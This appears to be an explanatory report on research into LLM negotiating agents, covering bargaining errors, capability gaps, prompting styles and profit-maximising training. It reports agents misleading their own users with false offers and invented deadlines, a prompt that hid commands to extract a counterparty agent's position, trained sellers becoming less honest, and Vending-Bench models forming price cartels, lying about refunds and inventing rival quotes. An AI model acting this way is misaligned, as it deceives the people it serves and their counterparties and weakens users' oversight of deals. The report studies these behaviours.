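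Stronger models agree to money-losing deals less often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts that set both a quantity and a payment. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 percent, and the strongest tier in none. On TERMS-Bench, seven of the 13 models never committed a critical violation, a category that covers breaking their own limit and making invalid moves. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, about 2 percent.

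Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 still tried to accept offers worse than no deal in 8.9 percent of negotiations when it was given only its own limit and the range of possible limits for the other side. The rate was 5.6 percent when it was also told whether a profitable deal existed, and zero when it was given the other side's exact limit. An agent needs only its own limit to recognise a loss, so a lack of information about the other side does not explain the mistake.

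### Haggling for too long

Zhu and colleagues stopped each negotiation after 30 rounds and counted it as deadlocked if the agents had neither agreed nor walked away. Deadlocks often happened because the buyer's agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller's agent had stated its minimum. They were most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. When the budget was below the seller's cost, no acceptable deal existed, so the buyer lost only time and computing power. But an agent that does not recognise a final offer can miss a deal worth taking.

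Agents can also lose money by taking too long to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they took an average of 2.98 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Because the experiment reduced the value of a deal with every round, the delay lost them 21 to 34 percent of the available surplus. The real loss per round may be tiny, since software agents can exchange offers in seconds. Without the penalty for delay, the agents captured 95.4 percent of the surplus. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but found more valuable contracts, so the extra rounds were not entirely wasted.

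Agents can also lose deals by asking for too much when they can't revise their prices. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When the agents could see everyone's exact price limits, and not just how those limits ranked, sellers asked for more, and buyers running on nine of the ten models offered less. Many profitable trades then failed because the bid was below the asking price. In auctions among copies of Claude Opus 5.5, the gains from trade fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum.

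### Giving without getting

When a sale has several terms, a good negotiator gives ground on those that matter little to its principal in exchange for gains on those that matter more. A car dealer might offer a longer warranty and ask for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make such trades. Two agents running on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities, and in some runs one or both also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Deals were scored on a scale where 0 meant no better than walking away and 1 meant ideal.

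| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The list did not help the seller when only the seller had it. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, and the buyer's rose by 0.069, which is probably not chance.

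The agents had understood the lists, as more than 70 percent of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's main priorities halfway through the negotiation was correct. But sellers tended to use their knowledge to please the buyer, while buyers held back what the seller wanted. An agent that made a concession rarely improved its own most important terms in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior got almost nothing in return, as their average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

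Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. Each proposed exchange could make sense on its own, but the agents did not build on each other's proposals from turn to turn.

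### When the better-informed side gets less

Knowing the other side's reservation price should be a larger advantage than knowing its priorities. A seller who knows the buyer will pay up to $100 can hold out for $99, while a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit risks losing the deal by holding out. Standard bargaining models therefore predict that the informed side can take most of the surplus.

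Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite in five models that they had not trained to bargain for profit. Each model played 80 trials in each of four conditions: both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An uninformed agent knew only a range for the other side's reservation price. The agents had up to six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

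The table gives the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's, so a negative number means that the buyer did better.

| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
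| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

The informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller got 29 percent of the surplus and the buyer 70 percent, with the rest lost to failed deals. In the bicycle sale, that seller would have settled for about $72 even though it had been told the buyer could pay $100.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trace this result to the offers both sides made. Uninformed agents opened near the end of the range that was most favorable to them. In about two thirds of trials, their opening price was beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent of trials when both limits were known. For example, a buyer who thinks the bicycle seller's limit could be anywhere from $40 to $80 might open at $45, which a seller with a $60 limit cannot accept. The buyer then has to concede a lot, but still finishes ahead because it started so low. Not knowing the seller's limit works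 like one of Schelling's commitments, because it keeps the buyer from settling early.

The informed agents made slightly softer opening offers than when both sides were informed, and they conceded more. Their final offers were 13 to 21 percent of the surplus worse for them, or about $5 to $8 on the bicycle. The researchers suggest that an agent that knows a good deal exists tends to settle for it instead of pushing for a better one. Language explains only part of the result. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's barely changed.

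Being uninformed was unusually safe in this design because the possible limits of buyers and sellers never overlapped. Even an uninformed agent could work out that a deal was possible and that a tough opening was unlikely to end the talks. The older Qwen3-8B did not show the effect. In Erdogan and colleagues' turn-based negotiations, an informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed counterparty, so the order of moves also matters.

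TERMS-Bench helps distinguish agents that lack information from agents that fail to use it. Its simulated counterparty has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a bargaining stance. In some versions its messages contain clues to that stance, while in others they reveal little. All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus when the clues were present, by up to 6 percentage points, although for four the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

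The researchers also gave some agents the correct probabilities for the counterparty's hidden traits. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a strategy calculated to be the best against the simulator, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results slightly worse. When the researchers revealed the exact traits, Claude Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap, so its main trouble was acting under uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even then, because it could not act on what it knew.

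That makes it harder to interpret Claude Opus 4.7's poor results as an informed bargainer in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment. There it faced a copy of itself with its extended reasoning switched off, whereas TERMS-Bench used a scripted counterparty and the highest available reasoning setting. The lack of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because the GPT models did reason in the same experiment and still lost their advantage. Strong agents can use what they know in some settings, but a principal cannot assume that an agent with better information will get a better price.

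### Bargaining with the principal present

In most of these experiments, the agents received their instructions and then bargained alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when the principal stays involved, using 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. In some runs, one side's agent could consult a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who also had to approve the final deal.

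Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents with only written instructions. Their opening offers were more demanding on average, and they conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. The gain in earnings was 36 percent in a simple sale and 12 percent in the bicycle sale. It was close to zero in two games where the parties divided several kinds of items and could gain by finding good trades. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear improvement overall.

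The agents earned no more with a passive user, who sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", but they earned 7 percent more with a user who gave advice only at the start. The advice did not have to come from a stronger model to help, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra earned 9.6 percent more when the same model played the user.

But in 14.3 percent of the runs with an active user, the agent misled or pressured that user. It might misreport the counterparty's offer, claim to have sent a counteroffer that it had not sent, or invent a deadline. The rate was 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Even with a passive user, the rate averaged 8.6 percent. The agents also told the counterparty that a flexible preference was a fixed requirement in 17 percent of runs with an active user, compared with 3 percent without one.

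Misleading the user did not measurably raise or lower the agents' earnings. It still weakens the user's power to approve or reject a deal, because the user sees only what the agent reports. In one sale, an agent urged its user to accept by claiming the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

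## Does a stronger agent take more from a weaker one, and would its user notice?

A stronger agent usually gets a better price than a weaker one, and the limited evidence on real users suggests that people with the weaker agent may not notice. But there is no single ranking of agents by bargaining strength, because the same model can do well as a buyer and badly as a seller. How patient each side is can also matter more than which model it uses.

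### Real goods, unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market that the company ran for employees of its San Francisco office in December 2025. Sixty-nine volunteers each got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The answers shaped each agent's instructions. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the volunteers again.

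Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people later exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. Participants did not learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey. The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

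Anthropic randomly assigned models to people in the mixed markets, so it could compare how the same people and items did with each model.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (could be chance) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

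Each price effect was 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. The median price was $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Opus was assigned at random, but the deals that went through were not a random sample. Anthropic notes that the price estimates might overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. The user benefits either way, but part of the advantage would then come from choosing the right counterparty rather than from haggling. The estimates also do not show how the two sides divided the surplus, so a seller who gets an extra $2.68 may still have less than half of it.

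The difference in the number of deals may matter more than the difference in price. People in the real market averaged about 5.4 deals each, counting each of the 186 deals once for the buyer and once for the seller, so two fewer deals is a large loss. Some of the deals that Haiku agents missed may have gone to Opus agents competing for the same goods.

### What the participants noticed

Survey participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, with the deals that Opus made for them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

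Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The rankings are weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. The nearly identical fairness ratings are better evidence.

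Participants also knew more than most users would, because they saw the results of all four markets. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 through a single agent never finds out that another agent would have got $65. But the sets of goods differed, and someone could sensibly prefer the set with worse prices if it included something they really wanted. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which a good price would not have made up for.

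All the participants were Anthropic employees who had chosen to take part. They traded with coworkers for small sums, in a market that Anthropic did not try to make competitive. People selling a car might examine their results more closely, and they might face counterparties who try harder to exploit them.

### Asking for a tougher agent

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to come across as nice to their coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. The items that did sell went for about $6 more, but these sellers also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could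 also be chance.

The agents could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up the act throughout its negotiations. The experiment gives no sign that users can make up for a weaker model by asking it to be tough. But it does not rule out a small benefit, because Anthropic did not assign the bargaining instructions at random, and people who ask for aggression may differ from others in ways that affect their prices.

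Changes to the software around a model may help more. *PieArena* (2026) tested models with and without software designed to support their negotiating. The software improved the weaker models a lot and the leading ones only modestly, so it can close some of the gap between agents without changing the model.

### Measuring what the stronger side takes

A comparison of two models from the same company can't show whether the advantage keeps growing as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games of three types. The agents divided items among themselves, bargained over a treaty, or decided as a group which shared projects to pay for (participatory budgeting). The study measured general capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

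A higher payoff does not by itself show that an agent exploited anyone. Suppose two agents divide a painting and a clock. The first values the painting at 80 points and the clock at 20, while the second values them at 40 and 60. The Nash bargaining solution gives the painting to the first agent and the clock to the second, because the product of their gains is 80 × 60 = 4,800, the highest possible without splitting an item. The first agent gets 20 points more than the second, but it has not taken more than its fair share. If it talked the second agent into giving up the clock as well, it would have 100 points, the second would have none, and the total would fall from 140 to 100.

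An April 2026 version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* therefore uses an exploitation index, which compares the outcome with a fair baseline. For items and treaties, the baseline is the Nash bargaining solution. For budgeting, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay for a shared project according to how much they value it. If a $90 project is worth $100 to one agent's principal and $50 to another's, they pay $60 and $30 under a simple version of the rule. If the first agent persuades the second to split the cost equally, it saves its own principal $15 at the other principal's expense.

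More capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker agents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models, which suggests a user could lose out even with a fairly good agent.

The pattern varied by game. In the later version of the research, treaty bargaining was more stable under differences in capability than item allocation or participatory budgeting. But in the April version, the signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and treaties, so it is too early to consider treaties safe for the weaker side. In participatory budgeting, the agents' main difficulty when money was scarce was coordinating with one another.

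*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capable models did not always do better in highly competitive games. Giving a model more computing power for reasoning did not reliably help it bargain either. Preliminary tests with more than two agents suggested that stronger agents could keep or sometimes increase their advantage, partly through coalitions.

### The same model can be strong in one role and weak in another

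A general ranking of models is a poor guide to who will win a particular negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of supply contracts, agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the strongest tier captured 98.9 percent of the available surplus and the weakest tier 91.0 percent, before counting the cost of delay. How the buyer and seller divided that surplus depended more on which company had made the model. Buyers took an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

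The researchers then had the three companies' leading models negotiate with one another.

| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |

Qwen3-Max was a better buyer than GPT-5.2 and a much worse seller. A company that chose Qwen3-Max for its general ability and used it to sell would have given away almost three quarters of the surplus. The researchers can't say which part of each developer's training produced these differences.

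Patience had a larger effect than either the company or the tier. The instructions gave both agents the share of a deal's value that each side would lose with every round of delay, and the more patient side lost less. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer's average share was about 67 percent when the buyer was much more patient and 26 percent when the seller was. Among deals between copies of the same model, patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's main factors could explain. Those factors explained only about 15 percent of all the variation, so the result of any single negotiation remained hard to predict.

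A principal might therefore gain by telling an agent to act more patient than the principal is. This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions failed, but the agents in the supply-contract experiment knew each other's patience for certain, which real counterparties rarely would.

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) also found that results depended on the role. Six models bargained over an item that the seller valued at 40 units and the buyer at 60, and each model played 120 games in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet sold well but bought badly. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. GPT-4.1 bargained much better, but general benchmarks rank the two models close together, so a user comparing benchmark scores would not have seen the difference.

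Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful model, was still predictable. In games between copies of it, the final price followed the opening price very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. The correlation for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 0.78. Both models also tended to open at round numbers, especially 50, across a wide range of costs. Ríos and colleagues warn that such predictability could make the models easier to exploit.

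### When there is no surplus to create

In a sale, a stronger agent can partly make up for taking a larger share by finding a better deal for both sides, but that is impossible in a zero-sum game. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new card games with betting and hidden information, so that models could not rely on solutions they had seen in training. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games.

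For 27 of the games, the researchers calculated equilibrium play exactly and had ten of the models play against it. The five leading models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate. In 99.1 percent of its decisions, no other move would have earned more against the equilibrium opponent.

An agent can break even with an equilibrium player and still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock breaks even with an equilibrium player but loses to one that always plays paper. The strongest models in GENSTRAT were similarly predictable, almost always giving the same answer in situations where equilibrium play would vary. GENSTRAT estimates that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from this habit in the top models and 0.13 in the weakest, but these estimates assume that the rest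 of each model's play is perfect.

Strong models can take full advantage of a predictable opponent once they know how it plays. The researchers gave some models a written description of a programmed opponent's strategy. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response to that strategy and 1 is the best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 on the five games the researchers could check. Without the description, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way.

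The gap between the best and worst models was also larger in more complicated games, at 5.6 chips a game in the eight hardest compared with 3.3 overall. Higher stakes explain part of the increase, but the gap was still 35 percent larger after the researchers adjusted for them. Stronger models gained the most in games where the best move depended on what would happen later in the deal.

The card-game results carried over to some extent to games closer to commerce. Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games, including a market and a negotiation, and the models finished in nearly the same order as before. Rankings in the betting games predicted that order better than LMArena ratings did.

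### Does the weaker side share in the gains?

Stronger agents may find deals that weaker agents would miss, but whether both sides benefit depends on how they split the surplus. Suppose two weak agents capture an average of only $28 of the $40 surplus in the bicycle sale, because some of their negotiations fail, and they split it equally, so each principal gets $14. If one side switches to a stronger agent and the average total rises to $38, the other side is better off as long as it gets at least 37 percent of the new total. If it gets only 30 percent, it receives $11.40 instead of $14, even though the two sides together are $10 better off.

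In the supply-contract study, the weaker model got less when it faced a stronger one. GPT-5-mini kept about 58 percent of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, but 48 percent when it sold to GPT-5.2. As a buyer, its share fell from 42 percent against a copy of itself to 35 percent against GPT-5.2. The total surplus hardly changed, because two copies of GPT-5-mini already captured nearly all that was available, so GPT-5.2 gained mostly at GPT-5-mini's expense.

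The weakest agents leave more room for improvement. When GPT-4o-mini negotiated with itself, it captured only 85 percent of the surplus, and one side lost money in 36 percent of the deals. A user of such an agent might do better against a strong counterparty that proposes sensible contracts. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* did not pair its weakest models with its strongest, so it does not show how much of the extra surplus the weaker side would keep. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* concludes that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, so one side may still end up worse off.

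The obvious response to having the weaker agent is to get a better one, but that depends on money and access as well as skill. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Consumer agents already vary in quality. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payments company Visa, with Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scoring highest.

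A weak agent may still be better than none. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that unequal agents could create a new form of inequality, but argues that agents could also greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. Someone who loses a few dollars to a stronger agent might have lost more by dealing with a large company alone, or might never have found time to sell the bicycle. Project Deal offers some support for this, since 46 percent of the participants asked said they would pay for a similar service. But nobody in the experiment haggled in person, so there is no way to tell whether the people with Haiku did better or worse than they would have alone.

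## What happens when agents are told or trained to bargain harder?

Telling an agent to be tough can get it better terms, but friendlier agents reach more deals. Training a model to maximise profit has stronger effects, and it can make the model less honest even when nobody rewards lying. In long business simulations, several leading models have colluded to fix prices or invented rival offers to make money, although the worst-behaved model has not always earned the most.

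### Warm and dominant instructions

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so they differed only in their instructions. In the first version of the study, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics).

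Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often but claimed less value in each one. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several terms to settle, the extra deals outweighed the lower value per deal, so warm agents earned more overall. Dominant agents claimed more value per deal, though in the negotiations with several terms this came partly at the expense of the joint gain.

Either a friendly or a pushy agent can do better, depending on how often talks fail. Suppose a friendly buyer's agent pays $82 for the bicycle and reaches a deal in 90 percent of its negotiations. A pushy agent pays only $76 but fails to reach a deal more often. The table counts a failed sale as zero.

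| Buyer's agent | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 90% | $16.20 | $19.80 | $36.00 |
| Pushy, with patient sellers | 80% | $19.20 | $12.80 | $32.00 |
| Pushy, with sellers who leave easily | 60% | $14.40 | $9.60 | $24.00 |

The pushy agent earns more for its principal if it closes more than 67.5 percent of its negotiations. If a failed sale also costs the buyer $20 in bus fares, it has to close about 78 percent. Even when it earns more, the two sides together gain less than they would with the friendly agent.

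The competition is a limited guide to writing instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign the styles at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The competition also tested only single encounters, so it could not measure any repeat business that warmth might bring. The counterparties' agents did rate warm agents more highly, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of human negotiators. In Project Deal, asking for aggressive bargaining made no clear difference to prices.

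A prompt can ask an agent to be both warm and dominant. The most successful prompt overall told the agent to work out its goals, acceptable prices and the counterparty's likely priorities before bargaining, and to keep that analysis secret. The agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and still left its counterparties among the most satisfied. Many current models already reason before they reply, so the same prompt might help them less.

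The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its position, then objected to any worse offer. Counterparties rated the experience in the bottom 4 percent, which kept the agent from winning the overall prize. Its prompt's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation services to large corporations.

### Models that got the same advice

Models can respond differently to identical instructions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gave five models the same advice, which included opening aggressively and pacing their concessions. The models bargained over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon in 15,000 negotiations, where neither side knew the other's reservation price or whether a profitable deal existed.

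OpenAI's o3 was the toughest opener, asking as a seller for about three times its reservation price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. For the bicycle, that would mean opening at $182 instead of about $120. It then came down faster than any other seller, giving up 55 percent of its remaining room in an average round. When a profitable deal was possible, it closed the sale 95.6 percent of the time and took 77 percent of the surplus in those sales, both the highest of the five models.

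Gemini 2.5 Flash was the softest buyer. It gave up 67 percent of its remaining room to concede in each round and ended talks sooner than the other buyers. It took only 24.3 percent of the surplus and closed 86.4 percent of the possible deals, both the lowest among the buyers, so conceding quickly did not get it more deals.

This does not contradict the competition's result about warmth, because an agent can be friendly and still concede slowly on price. The five models differ in more than toughness, so the tournament can't show that o3's high opening caused its success. Some of the usual trade-off between price and agreement also remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded slowly as a seller, took 72.6 percent of the surplus but had the lowest deal rate of any seller, 91.7 percent.

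Some counterparties also accepted losses under pressure. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, and the right result was no deal. Sellers facing o3 still sold below their own minimum price in 5 percent of these cases on average, compared with at most 0.4 percent against any other buyer. The rate was 11.5 percent when GPT-4.1 was the seller. These sales had no surplus to divide, so o3's gain came entirely from the seller's loss.

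### Training a seller to make money

Unlike an instruction, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues used this method in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) to train a seller based on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B. The seller had one product to sell and seven messages to divide among three buyers. It did not know the buyers' budgets, and the buyers could not see one another's conversations.

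For each sale, the seller's reward was its share of the gap between its cost and the list price. Ending without a deal earned 0, and breaking a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost, earned −1. In the first dozen training updates, the seller stopped selling at a loss. Over the next 18, it closed more deals, but for little more than cost. After that, it learned to hold out for a price close to the list price and to find the buyer with the most money.

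The table shows the results on 128 products that the seller had not seen in training.

| Seller | Deals closed | Share of the gap won per sale | Sales made to the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 35.5% | 5% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 82.8% | 70% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 68.0% | 18% | 38% |

GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers than the trained seller did, but it often settled with one who had less to spend. Its general ability therefore did not make up for its lack of training on this task, though GPT-5.1 is now several releases old.

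Liu and colleagues then changed the market to have five buyers and less restricted opening offers. The trained seller closed 70.7 percent of its negotiations, compared with 95.1 percent for GPT-5.1. It still earned about a third more than GPT-5.1 on average, because it took 77 percent of the gap in each sale and GPT-5.1 took 42 percent. The new buyers were all versions of one model from the same training run as the old buyer, so the test is weak evidence of how the seller would do against people or unrelated agents.

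The details of a model's reward affect what it learns. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also trained two smaller Qwen3 models. The models first imitated negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 for a reward, which brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the gains on price. The researchers blame a reward that did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from foolishly accepting one. In the multi-buyer experiment, the seller could learn the difference because refusing a bad deal scored 0 and selling at a loss scored −1.

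### Honesty falls as profit rises

Neither of these studies measured whether training made the agents less honest. But in an example from Liu and colleagues, the trained seller tells a buyer that it "cannot accept less than list price", which is $34.99 for a stroller accessory that cost the seller $18.75. It later sells to the same buyer for $32.50. Before training, the model had sold the same product for $19 to the only buyer it contacted. The reward depended only on the price and the rules, so a false statement that raised the price also raised the reward. People who haggle often bluff like this, but Anthropic's standard for Claude would rule it out.

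Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the effect on honesty directly by training Qwen3-8B, with two different methods, to maximise its own share of the surplus. They trained it first as a buyer facing an untrained seller, then as a seller facing an untrained buyer. When only the buyer knew both reservation prices, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45 percent of the surplus with either method, or $18 on the bicycle. When only the seller knew both, training the seller raised the average price by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the method. With the stronger method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average.

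Honesty scores, on the 0-to-4 scale, fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. The training did not reward deception, and it penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Trained buyers also became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit, so agents that bargain harder are not always more careful.

When the agents could exchange only price offers and no messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost vanished in one comparison, which suggests that it had been getting better prices through what it wrote. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 percent. It made aggressive offers and apparently needed the conversation to get them accepted.

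Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling near an equal split, and more negotiations failed. The combined gain fell by as much as 14 percent of the surplus, or $5.60 on the bicycle. In one version, the seller gained the equivalent of $6 and the buyer lost $8.80. Two principals who both train their agents this way can end up with less between them, like the owners who hire tough managers.

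The changes in price and honesty went in the same direction for goods in three higher price ranges, and honesty also fell when a second model graded it. But all the training used one small model with its reasoning switched off, and the agents never met the same counterparty twice. Larger models might respond differently, particularly if a lie could lose them later business.

Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern outside bargaining. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Although the models had instructions to remain truthful, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation.

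### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, gives an agent many more ways to misbehave than a single negotiation does. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes hostile suppliers as well as buying stock and setting prices, and each score is an average of five runs. The model starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing machines at one location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

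Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in the solo test in February 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had averaged just under $5,500. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a worrying trend in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. These models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

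Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better and earned much less. Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether collusion could get it reported, then colluded anyway and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed prices.

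Most of the failures listed in the company's post, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and refused to cut prices when sales stopped. It did much better with less reasoning, possibly because long reasoning filled its working memory and made it lose track of earlier events. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that gap could come from Opus 4.7's willingness to lie, but the post doesn't separate the effect of lying from that of negotiating skill.

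The next model partly returned to the old conduct. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally prone to collude. But Fable 5 was also the only model to start any price-fixing in five Arena runs.

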